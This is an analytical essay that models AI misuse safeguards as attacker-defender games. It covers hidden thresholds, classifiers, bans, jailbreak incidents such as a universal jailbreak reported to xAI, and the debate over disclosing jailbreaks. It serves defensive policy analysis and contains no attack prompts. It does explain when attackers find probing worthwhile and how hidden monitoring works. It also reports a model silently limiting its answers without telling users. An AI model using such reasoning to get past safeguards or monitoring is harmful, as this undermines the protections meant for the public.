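# Attacker-defender games over AI safeguards when the attacker does not know how strong the defence is

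## The players, the safeguards and what each side knows

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards, which are any measures to stop users from getting harmful help, such as help with writing malware or growing a dangerous pathogen. Attackers are users who try to get that help anyway. An input or procedure that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and one that works across many kinds of harmful request is a universal jailbreak. Each side lacks information the other has. The company does not know which users are malicious, and the attacker does not know how strong the safeguards are or how much suspicious activity will lead to a review or a ban.

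Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, has long been applied to contests like this, particularly in cybersecurity. The question here is whether the attacker's ignorance of the defence's strength offers any protection, especially when the attacker has ample money, time and accounts.

### The layers, and how much of them a user sees

Developers rarely rely on one measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who combines refusal training, automated classifiers, identity checks, account bans with reports to the police, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily repairs. Real deployments are similar, and what a user can observe differs considerably between layers.

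Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Users can see when a request is refused, but they can't see exactly what the model will refuse, and this varies between users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, explains that the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company judges to be higher risk. OpenAI also published results showing that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can infer from these results that this safeguard has improved, but can't work out their own chance of success, because their requests may not resemble the ones OpenAI tested.

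Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check requests on the way in and answers on the way out. When one fires on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice, and by default a less capable Claude model answers under its own name, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic also lists the subjects that set off the classifiers. But it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to fire on many requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. A blocked user therefore cannot tell whether the request came close to real danger or only fell within the margin. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026), so a user who gets an answer presumably cannot tell whether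 the request was allowed or monitored.

Users know even less about monitoring across conversations. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, part of OpenAI's documentation for developers, the company may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds". It gives no figures for these thresholds. The withdrawal can affect one person or a whole organisation, and the user learns of it afterwards from an error code. On a help page for ordinary users, OpenAI adds that a high volume of risky-looking requests can lead to extra checks on everything an account sends, including unrelated requests. These checks have no fixed duration, and new activity extends them. A hidden threshold is a level of suspicious activity that triggers such a response and that the user does not know.

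Users are told when they are banned, but are given little explanation. A security researcher who goes by log4j said that OpenAI closed his account for "Cyber Abuse". As of 28 October 2026, according to the Vietnamese article *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, OpenAI had not confirmed which activity had triggered the flag. Identity checks are partly meant to stop banned users from simply opening another account. They also change the defence that a given person faces, since security professionals whom OpenAI has vetted get fewer classifier refusals than other users. The strength of the defence therefore depends on the combination of system, account and request, which the models below simplify to either weak or strong.

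Users see less of repairs than of any other part of the defence, and usually notice only that something has stopped working. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its models every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

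A developer can also hide the fact that a safeguard has acted. A user who cannot tell a failed attempt from a successful one learns very little from trying. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a hidden safeguard against requests about building frontier language models. The system limited its own effectiveness without telling the user, although Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the model's technical documentation. The concealment damaged legitimate customers' trust in Anthropic, and two days later, after an outcry, the company was already making the measure visible. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas invisible ones could be narrower and quicker to ship.

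No common standard governs how much AI companies disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, notes that developers vary widely in how much they share.

### The attackers, and what success is worth to them

The least capable attacker is the lone novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as a person with little or no experience in the field of harm and less than $30,000 to spend. The most capable are skilled groups, often working for a state, that pursue one target over a long campaign. Security specialists call them advanced persistent threats. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense*, describe such attackers as patient, and say they research thoroughly beforehand and can learn the defender's habits as they go. Criminal groups with money but no state backing fall in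 between.

The distinction matters because the safety case that Clymer and colleagues construct covers only novices. One of its safeguards assumes that attackers have little money. The developer buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price drops to what a novice might pay, but a state can pay more. The hard case here is a well-resourced attacker who values success highly and whose main constraint is not money, time or accounts.

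Bypassing a safeguard is worth only what it lets an attacker do beyond what their other tools already allow. Those tools include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run at home, out of reach of the developer's monitors and bans. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a harmless case in which Matt Brown, a security consultant who had met cyber restrictions in commercial systems, used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in his own gas monitor. A malicious user has the same option.

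V is the value of a successful jailbreak minus the value of the attacker's best alternative. The first criterion in Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks makes the same comparison, measuring how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The Amazon finding scored low on this criterion because, when Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7, identified the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. V can therefore be small even for a rich attacker. A state with a good model of its own may want the result very badly and still gain little by breaking into someone else's system. V falls when open-weight models improve and rises when a guarded model pulls ahead.

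### A game with one attempt

In a small example game, a developer runs a defence that is either weak or strong. The developer knows which, but the attacker does not. Game theorists call this kind of private fact the player's type. The attacker's belief, w, is the probability they assign to the defence being weak. It starts at a prior, the value held before any evidence comes in. The attacker can make one attempt or none. An attempt fails against a strong defence and succeeds with probability q against a weak one. Whether or not it succeeds, it requires fees, hours and skill, which together reduce the attacker's payoff by c. A failed attempt also brings an expected penalty K, which is the probability that the developer detects it times the resulting loss, such as a lost account or exposure.

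Staying out leaves the attacker with the best alternative, which counts as zero because V already subtracts it. Success brings V − c, and failure brings −c − K. The overall chance of success is w·q, so the attempt is worth making if

w·q·V > c + (1 − w·q)·K.

Solving for w gives the cutoff belief, below which the attempt is not worth its cost:

w* = (c + K) / (q·(V + K)).

If failure carries no penalty, K is zero and this shrinks to w* = c/(q·V).

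As an invented example, suppose V is $100,000, q is one in five and c is $500. With no penalty, the attacker tries whenever they think the chance of a weak defence is above 2.5 per cent. An expected penalty, K, of $5,000 raises that cutoff to about 26 per cent, which is a real obstacle. But if V rises to $10 million and the penalty stays the same, the cutoff falls below 0.3 per cent. This is the central difficulty in deterring a well-resourced attacker through uncertainty. As V grows, the attacker must be more confident that the defence is strong before they will hold back, unless K grows too.

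The game overstates the defender's strength by assuming that a strong defence never fails. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. If a strong defence occasionally fails, and a failed attempt carries no penalty beyond c, an attacker will try whenever the small chance of success times V exceeds c. This holds even if the attacker is certain that the defence is strong, so uncertainty about the defence's type does not affect the decision.

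The assumption that the developer knows its own type is also generous. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the same international review, notes that the pace of development makes it difficult to test safeguards under realistic conditions. The Amazon finding reached the US government within three days of Fable 5's release, after what Anthropic had said were thousands of hours of testing.

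| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | the attacker's belief: the probability that the defence is weak |
| q | the chance that one attempt succeeds against a weak defence |
| V | the value of success over the attacker's best alternative |
| c | the cost of an attempt |
| K | the expected penalty: the chance of detection after a failed attempt times the loss it causes |
| w* | the cutoff belief, below which a further attempt is not worth its cost |

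These symbols keep their meaning in all later sections.

### Equilibrium, with and without time

A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best replies to each other, given what each player knows and believes about the others' types. In the game so far, the developer has no move to make, so the equilibrium consists only of the attack rule. That changes once the developer can choose to spend money on a stronger defence. Huang and Zhu describe how a developer may be tempted to pass off a primitive system as a sophisticated one, since this deters attackers equally well and costs less. But if many developers do this, most defences are weak, attackers come to expect it, and attacking becomes worthwhile again. The defender therefore can't choose the prior w, which in equilibrium has to match what developers actually do.

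Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends the requirement to games played over time. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, states its two conditions. At every stage each player's strategy must be the best available given current beliefs, and those beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Bayes' rule reweights each possibility by how probable it made the evidence. Suppose that before the attacker decides, the developer publishes the result of an outside test, which a strong defence always passes and a weak one passes half the time. An attacker who began at w = 0.3 and sees a pass should move to

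(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.18.

If the cutoff is 26 per cent, as in the $100,000 example with a penalty, that pass deters an attacker who would otherwise have tried.

But developers choose what to publish. If a developer with a weak defence can always arrange to pass the test, every developer publishes a pass, the attacker learns nothing and the belief stays at 0.3. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike. If a weak defence can never pass, the result reveals the developer's type, and the equilibrium is separating. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. How much this should change an attacker's belief depends on whether a company with weaker safeguards could truthfully have said the same.

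The rule also gives no updated belief when a player takes an action that has zero probability under the equilibrium strategies. Huang and Zhu reset the belief to its starting value in that case, but this is a convention, and other conventions can support other equilibria.

In some games, the defender fixes a policy first, and the attacker observes it before choosing the best response. This is called Stackelberg commitment. The policy can involve chance, such as a published probability that a human will review a flagged account. A company that keeps a threshold hidden has not made this kind of commitment about that threshold.

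### What exactly the attacker does not know

People who argue over secrecy often mean different things by it. An attacker may not know the defence's design, meaning which layers exist, what they check and how they connect. An attacker who knows the design may still not know the defence's strength, meaning how often the classifiers miss an attack or where a threshold is set. An attacker who knows both may still not know the outcome of a random draw, such as whether a particular conversation goes to a human reviewer.

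Observation affects the three differently. The attacker's uncertainty about strength, which w describes, shrinks with evidence, and even one failed attempt provides some. Uncertainty about a fresh random draw does not shrink in the same way. Someone who has watched a thousand draws knows the odds better but can't predict the next result any better than before. A threshold can belong to either class. Attackers can discover one that the developer sets once for everybody, but one drawn anew for each account or each week always stays partly unpredictable.

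Ignorance of a safeguard's design is harder to put in a formula, because the true design may not be among the possibilities the attacker considers, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) study a security game whose players have this limitation. They prove that, under their method, a player's beliefs settle on the best fit among the models the player considers, which may not be the true one. They give an example in which defenders made this kind of mistake. In 2017 analysts took the NotPetya malware, which was built to destroy, for ransomware because it resembled an earlier strain, and many organisations responded as if it were ransomware. An attacker who has never considered that a safeguard might silently degrade answers is in a similar position until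 somebody publishes that it does.

### Deterring and defeating

A defence defeats an attacker if the attempts fail, and deters one if the attacker does not try or stops trying. In the small game, a strong defence defeats every attempt, whatever the attacker believes. A weak defence defeats an attempt only by luck, which happens four times in five if q is one in five, and otherwise relies on deterrence. Uncertainty about strength affects the outcome only through deterrence. It may keep one attacker away from a weak defence and lead another to try a strong one, which the developer will usually mind less than an attack on a weak defence.

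Measurements of safeguards tend to blend the two. Clymer and colleagues have a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, record how long each harmful answer takes to obtain. They add that time to the time a misuse attempt would take anyway, and compare the total with an estimate of how long novices are willing to keep going. In their model, risk falls because people give up. This is a sensible way to estimate c, but the model has no term for what the attacker believes, so it leaves out any protection that comes from the attacker's doubt.

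There are four positions on how much such protection is worth. The strictest is that a developer should count only on safeguards that would hold against an attacker who knew everything about them except a few replaceable secrets. Advocates of concealment answer that an attacker who cannot tell weak defences from strong ones will leave some weak ones alone, so hiding strength adds protection that openness would lose. Sceptics reply that anyone with the resources to keep trying will learn the strength or get lucky, so uncertainty at best delays them. The fourth position is that K and the speed of repair matter most, because costly failures and short-lived successes can make even a rich attacker stop.

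## The case for a defence that holds when the attacker knows it

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an enemy should be able to steal a whole military cipher system without causing its users any trouble. Only the key, the short secret that sets the system up for particular users, has to stay hidden, and they should be able to change it easily. Petitcolas (2023) generalises from this in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, arguing that every secret in a security system is a place where it can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

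The mathematician Claude Shannon later made this an explicit assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He supposes that the enemy knows every transformation the cipher can apply and how likely its users are to choose each key, but not which key they chose. He calls this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", but also thinks it realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He compares it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent discovers a player's strategy.

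For an AI company, the rule means planning for an attacker who has read its internal documents, including the list of layers, the classifiers' error rates and the conditions for a ban. Such an attacker knows whether the defence is weak, so w is either 0 or 1. The practical argument for the rule is that a company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but redesigning a safeguard may take months, and the company may not know that the design has leaked.

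The same reasoning applies to testing. Running a fixed list of old jailbreaks against a new classifier shows only whether it stops those jailbreaks. Real attackers notice what fails and change their approach, so a tester needs the same freedom and, ideally, full knowledge of the defence. A fixed list can easily miss what *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) calls "fragile safety", where a system blocks one particular request while many similar requests would succeed.

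### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

A defender need not lose by revealing a strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in a two-player game a leader who commits first, and can commit to a randomised strategy, does at least as well as in the equilibria of the same game with simultaneous moves.

In a simultaneous equilibrium, the attacker is often indifferent between several replies and mixes them, so the defender's result is an average over those replies. At least one of them must leave the defender no worse off than the average. A defender who moves first can announce almost the same odds, shifted just enough that the attacker strictly prefers that reply. This shift is impossible in some games with exact ties, which von Stengel and Zamir treat separately.

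As an invented example, an owner has two shops and one guard, who can watch only one shop each night. A thief can break into one shop a night and gets nothing from a guarded one. If the north shop is unguarded, the thief gains 6 and the owner loses 9. If the south shop is unguarded, the thief gains 3 and the owner loses 3. (The units are thousands of dollars.)

If the guard always stands in the north, the thief goes south every night and the owner loses 3 each time. If neither side announces anything, in equilibrium the guard stands in the north two nights in three, which gives the thief an expected 2 from either shop. The thief goes north one night in four, so the owner loses an average of 2.25 wherever the guard is posted.

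Now suppose the owner publishes a policy of placing the guard in the north with probability 67 per cent each night. The thief expects 0.33 × 6 = 1.98 from the north shop and 0.67 × 3 = 2.01 from the south shop, so he goes south. The owner's average loss falls to 2.01.

| What the thief knows about the 67 per cent policy | Where the thief goes | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The odds, but not tonight's draw | South | 2.01 |
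| Nothing, and guesses that the odds are even | North | 2.97 |
| The odds and tonight's draw | Whichever shop is unguarded | 4.98 |

Publishing the odds helps the owner, but leaking the nightly draw more than doubles the loss. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the odds are the system and the draw is the key. The draw makes a good key because it is useless by morning and can be replaced with another roll of the dice. The thief who guesses the odds wrongly does more damage than the one who knows them, because the owner chose them with an informed thief in mind. A different wrong guess might have helped the owner. Partial disclosure can sometimes steer an attacker towards such a guess, which is part of the case for concealment.

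Researchers call models like this Stackelberg security games. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) reports that the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used them to schedule patrols and other protection, saving the US government over $100 million.

The thief in the example always attacks somewhere. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, Wu and Amin (2018) let the attacker choose not to attack, and they assign a cost to both attack and defence. They find that if defence is cheap enough, a defender who moves first can deter the attacker completely by visibly giving a certain level of protection to every facility worth attacking. If defence costs too much, moving first brings no advantage, and the attacker always attacks.

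The level of protection needed depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In the model, an attacker who spends 5 on an attack and would gain 100 from it is deterred only if the protection works at least 95 per cent of the time. If the gain is 10,000, the figure is 99.95 per cent. An attacker with a very large potential gain is therefore still hard to deter, even when the defender commits in public.

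The attacker also has to see the commitment and believe it. Wu and Amin point to earlier work in which the first mover's advantage disappears once the attacker observes the defender's strategy with some noise. An attacker can watch airport patrols for a month, but nobody outside an AI company can easily check its claim that human reviewers read one flagged conversation in twenty. The theorem also covers only two players, and von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. An AI company faces many attackers, who may learn from each other.

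### Two Stackelberg models for AI

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to allocate scarce oversight at three stages of an AI system's life. During training, auditors would decide which human feedback to recheck for deliberate corruption. Before release, an evaluator would divide reviewers between fields such as coding, where errors may be common but fairly minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer but much more harmful. In deployment, a company would choose which model to trust with which task. In each case the defender randomises, because an attacker who can predict the checks will attack where there are none.

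They concede that attackers can't fully observe how a company audits, although attackers can often learn parts of it, such as whose work tends to get rechecked. They call the Stackelberg assumption conservative because a policy that survives partial leaks will probably survive milder conditions. The shop example shows that this isn't guaranteed. The 67 per cent policy did worse against an ignorant thief than against an informed one, because the owner and the thief valued the shops differently. An owner who wanted a guarantee could post the guard in the north 75 per cent of the time and lose 2.25 on average wherever the thief went, as long as the draw stayed secret. That loss is slightly larger than the best result against an informed thief, but the owner doesn't have to guess what the thief knows about the policy.

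This is still a proposal, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the payoffs will be hard to estimate. Airport operators know roughly what a terminal is worth, but it is much less clear how much harm one corrupted training example does.

Han and Zhu apply the Stackelberg idea to jailbreaking. In each round of a conversation, the AI system accepts, refuses or redirects a request, and the attacker sees the response before writing the next one. A jailbreak scores 1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and otherwise both score 0. The model is useful because it lets a defender reason backwards from the end of the conversation and avoid a redirection that seems harmless now but may give the attacker an opening two messages later.

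But they assume perfect information, meaning that both players see everything that has happened so far. This leaves out most of the contest over safeguards. The defence has no hidden type, so the attacker's belief w plays no part, and the model has no hidden monitoring or later bans. The payoffs omit c and K, so the attacker has no reason to stop while any route to a jailbreak remains. They also include no penalty for turning away honest users, so a defender who refused every request would get the best possible score. The model therefore suits a worst-case test of a defence with no secrets, but it can't show whether adding a secret would help.

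### When secrecy works against the defender

The legal scholar Peter Swire compared two clichés in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the message that announced his paper. Computer security experts hold that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers and spies hold that loose lips sink ships. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to explain how both can be right by working out when openness helps and when it doesn't.

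*Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a summary on the security blog Shostack + Friends, describes the model as rating factors high or low rather than numerically. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy helps the defender a great deal in surveillance, for example. By this measure, the layers of an AI safeguard should be treated differently. An attacker learns something from every visible refusal, so secrecy about what the system refuses does not stay useful for long. The attacker learns much less per attempt from a silent flag that leads to a human review a week later, so keeping the flag secret may be sensible.

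Secrecy can also hurt the party that keeps it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a bank that uses a classifier to approve or deny loans. Applicants change their details to get approved, for instance by holding several credit cards, even though these changes are unrelated to whether they will repay. A bank that publishes its rule can predict these changes and raise its approval threshold to compensate. Applicants who would repay then have to make some effort too, but they know how much is enough.

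If the bank raises the bar and hides it, applicants have to estimate the rule from what happened to people they know. Since effort is costly, they aim just past the point where they think the line is, so even a small error can leave them short of it. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the bank's rule, f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it, and err is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when it uses the first rule and they respond to the second. They prove that the price is positive whenever the share of applicants whose result changes is more than twice the bank's error rate under openness. This is because hiding the rule can correct only the mistakes that the bank would have made in the open. If more than twice that many results change, most of the changes must be new mistakes.

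They tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending website. When each simulated applicant had seen only a few past decisions, secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, secrecy still raised it by about 4 points. They also found cases in which secrecy lowered the error rate.

This carries over to AI safeguards only partly. In the model, hiding the rule leads to the denial of some people who would have been approved under openness, but it never lets through anyone who would have been denied under openness. The bank does worse because it turns away people who would have repaid, and the price of opacity weights wrongful denials and wrongful approvals equally. A company that considers one usable pathogen recipe worse than a thousand needless refusals might choose secrecy given the same result.

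It seems more relevant that applicants with few connections estimated the rule least accurately and lost the most. Attackers who trade results with each other are well connected in this sense, while a biology student whose homework question gets blocked usually isn't. Ghalme and colleagues also quote an earlier warning from Hardt and others that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn it from its decisions. In Germany, volunteers pooled their data to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

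### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

Kerckhoffs's principle is about what designers should assume, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a working attack. The current dispute is about what should happen after an outsider finds one. Software companies mainly handle this through bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, and vulnerability disclosure programmes, which don't pay but often give the reporter some legal protection.

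Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40 per cent ran a bounty, 16 per cent ran an unpaid programme, and 36 per cent had no public channel for reports. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Google said it excluded them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks fully may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense for ordinary software, where the victim is usually another user, but it fits badly when a safeguard is meant to stop the user from doing harm.

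In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that existing channels for reporting jailbreaks keep too much secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies or a government. The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. They have a reason to grade them low because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

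Companies without such programmes can be even harder to reach. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The main argument for confidentiality is that a published jailbreak can do harm before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs. But they would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected companies at any time. Google says it prefers the reporting buttons in its products because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks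 from a few examples.

Keeping a jailbreak secret until a fix is ready fits Kerckhoffs's rule well, because the secret is small and soon expires. Keeping it secret after the fix is harder to defend on security grounds. A company could reply that old jailbreaks teach attackers how to build new ones, which in Swire's terms means that L is high even for an attack that no longer works. That is a reason to withhold technical detail, but not to hide how many serious jailbreaks outsiders found or how long the repairs took. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes security motives from competitive ones, and permanent silence about the number of failures serves the competitive motive much more clearly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a legal motive, since a record of known risks could help someone who later sues the company.

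Anthropic has shown that other terms are possible. After the US government's intervention over Fable 5, it opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the biological programme is stricter because of outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that software owners can repair a flaw after an attacker learns of it, and nobody can do the same for a recipe for a pathogen.

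For the longer term, they want an independent clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT coordinates repairs among the affected companies and publishes an advisory afterwards, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

### What could serve as a key

All this assumes that a defender can confine secrecy to something like a key, and an AI classifier doesn't obviously have one. Training produces a single boundary between allowed and blocked requests, which may be the same for every user and which the company can't quickly replace with an unrelated one. Shannon treats a cipher with only one possible key as a degenerate case with no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system can read the message. Attackers also learn more from failed guesses against a classifier. A wrong guess at a good key eliminates only that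 key, while a blocked request may hint at which similar requests would get through.

Some parts of a safeguard do work like keys, however. A company can choose at random which conversations a human reads, or draw a separate threshold for each account. The login details of the security professionals whom OpenAI has vetted are almost literally keys, since they reduce the classifier refusals a user meets and OpenAI can cancel them if someone steals them. Shannon also counts the choice of cipher as part of the key if the enemy doesn't know which of several is in use. A company that trained several different classifiers and assigned them to accounts at random would therefore have a key, but a small one. With four classifiers, an attacker would guess right one time in four.

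Most of these secrets also protect less than a cipher's key does. If an attacker gets a harmful answer and a reviewer reads the conversation the next day, the attacker still has the answer. Random review can deter people by raising the expected penalty, but unlike a good cipher, it doesn't make the attempt fail.

Under the strict position, the only possible requirement for the boundary itself is that it hold against an attacker who knows where it is, but Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible for any model. A company that agrees can still follow Kerckhoffs's principle in the rest of its design. It may also keep quiet about where the boundary is weak, provided that its case for releasing the system doesn't depend on those weaknesses staying secret.

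## The case for hiding how strong a defence is

Advocates of concealment think that keeping a system's strength secret can protect it, whereas Kerckhoffs considered such a secret a liability. States have long relied on such secrets. In the late 1990s Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but Saddam Hussein rejected a suggestion that his government remove all doubt about this, because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) call this "deterrence by doubt" in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*.

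Dusko Pavlovic made a theoretical case for concealment in *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011). Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any practical method of breaking a system. Pavlovic thinks the ingenuity needed to find such a method is also limited. He treats security as a game of incomplete information in which attacker and defender are each unsure of the other's type. The attacker probes the system to learn its weaknesses, while the defender watches the probes to learn the attacker's methods. The defender gains by revealing little about the system and learning more about the attacker. Pavlovic offers a framework but doesn't solve the game, so his paper doesn't show how much a defender should hide.

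### One attempt under three policies

The game with one attempt gives a more exact answer. Suppose V is 10, q is 0.5, c is 1 and failure carries no penalty, so K is 0. The cutoff belief is then

w* = 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.2.

If attackers initially put the probability that a defence is weak at 0.2 or less, a developer who reveals nothing deters all of them, even if its defence is weak. (I assume that attackers at exactly 0.2, who are indifferent, stay out.) If the developer published the truth, attackers would know which defences to attack. For example, if one defence in ten is weak, attackers never attack under secrecy but attack one time in ten under full disclosure.

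If the attacker initially believes the defence is equally likely to be weak or strong, secrecy does not deter an attack. An attempt has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 1.5, so the attacker always tries. Full disclosure halves the number of attempts, because the attacker does not attack strong defences. But the attempts it prevents would have failed anyway, so 25 per cent of attackers succeed under either policy.

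The developer can do better by disclosing only part of what it knows. Suppose it arranges for a report that always rates a strong defence "strong" and rates a weak one "strong" with probability p. An attacker who reads "strong" should then believe the defence is weak with probability

w·p / (w·p + 1 − w).

The developer wants p to be as high as possible without pushing this belief above w*. Setting the two equal gives

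p = w*·(1 − w) / (w·(1 − w*)),

which is 0.25 in the example. The attacker now tries only after reading "weak", and the probability of that is

w·(1 − p) = (w − w*) / (1 − w*) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

Attempts fall to 37.5 per cent and successes to 18.75 per cent. Both reductions come entirely from the quarter of weak defences that are rated as strong in the report.

### Splitting the attacker's belief

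Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The sender of a report chooses in advance how its contents will depend on the truth, and the receiver knows this rule and updates by Bayes' rule. The sender can't make the receiver more optimistic on average, because the possible beliefs after the report, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the prior. In the example, the report leaves the attacker at either 1 or 0.2. If x is the probability of ending at 1, then

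x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0.2 = 0.5,

and x is again 0.375.

These are the best two beliefs to aim for because the attacker will attack at any belief above 0.2. A report that leaves the attacker at 0.6 leads to an attack just as surely as one that leaves them at 1, but it accounts for less of the bad news. The developer therefore does best to put as much of the bad news as possible into the reports that will lead to an attack anyway.

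Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the same geometry in the 1960s, while studying arms control for the US government. They considered a repeated zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and only one of the two players knows which game they are playing. The informed player wants to use this knowledge, but doing so gradually reveals it to the other player. For each belief the other player might hold, Aumann and Maschler first calculated how well the informed player would do by ignoring the knowledge. The informed player's best long-run result is then given by the smallest concave curve on or above the graph of these values.

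A developer wants fewer attacks, so the construction is inverted and uses the highest convex curve that fits under the graph. Under secrecy, the graph of attacks against the attacker's belief w is flat at 0 up to w* and then jumps to 1. The convex curve is also 0 up to w*, but then rises in a straight line, with height (w − w*) / (1 − w*), to reach 1 at w = 1. The developer should reveal nothing where the curve touches the graph, as it does below w*. Partial disclosure reduces attacks where the curve is below the graph, as it is between w* and 1. Aumann and Maschler's theorem doesn't strictly cover this example, which has one attempt and isn't zero-sum, but the construction is the same.

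In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) give a practical way to compute such policies for games with several steps. In their game, only the defender knows which of several sites holds a valuable asset. At each step, the attacker moves across a map while the defender adds resources to one site, which may be a decoy. The attacker sees where the resources went and updates their belief about which site holds the asset.

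Perfect Bayesian equilibria are awkward to compute because the attacker's beliefs depend on the defender's strategy, which depends on those beliefs. Pan and colleagues combine the two by using the joint probability that the defender has a certain type and takes a certain action. This turns the game into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, although in the worst case the program's size grows exponentially with the number of steps in the game.

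In their worked example, the attacker initially gives the first of two sites a 20 per cent chance of holding the asset. The defender first reinforces that site 71 per cent of the time if it holds the asset and 16 per cent of the time if it doesn't. An attacker who sees the site reinforced therefore raises their estimate to 53 per cent. A few steps later, they may reach a fork where both routes have the same expected payoff at exactly this estimate. As in the persuasion example, the defender has moved the attacker's belief to the point of indifference.

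The defender's expected score is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the asset's location were public, an improvement of 19 per cent. This doesn't show how the policy would compare with revealing nothing. The defender is also hiding a location rather than a strength. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be hiding which of several layers stops most attacks.

### When hiding helps and when it backfires

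The benefit of concealment depends heavily on V. The table shows how often an attack occurs as V varies, with q fixed at 0.5, c at 1 and K at 0.

| V | w* | Prior w | Secrecy | Full disclosure | Best partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 49.9% |

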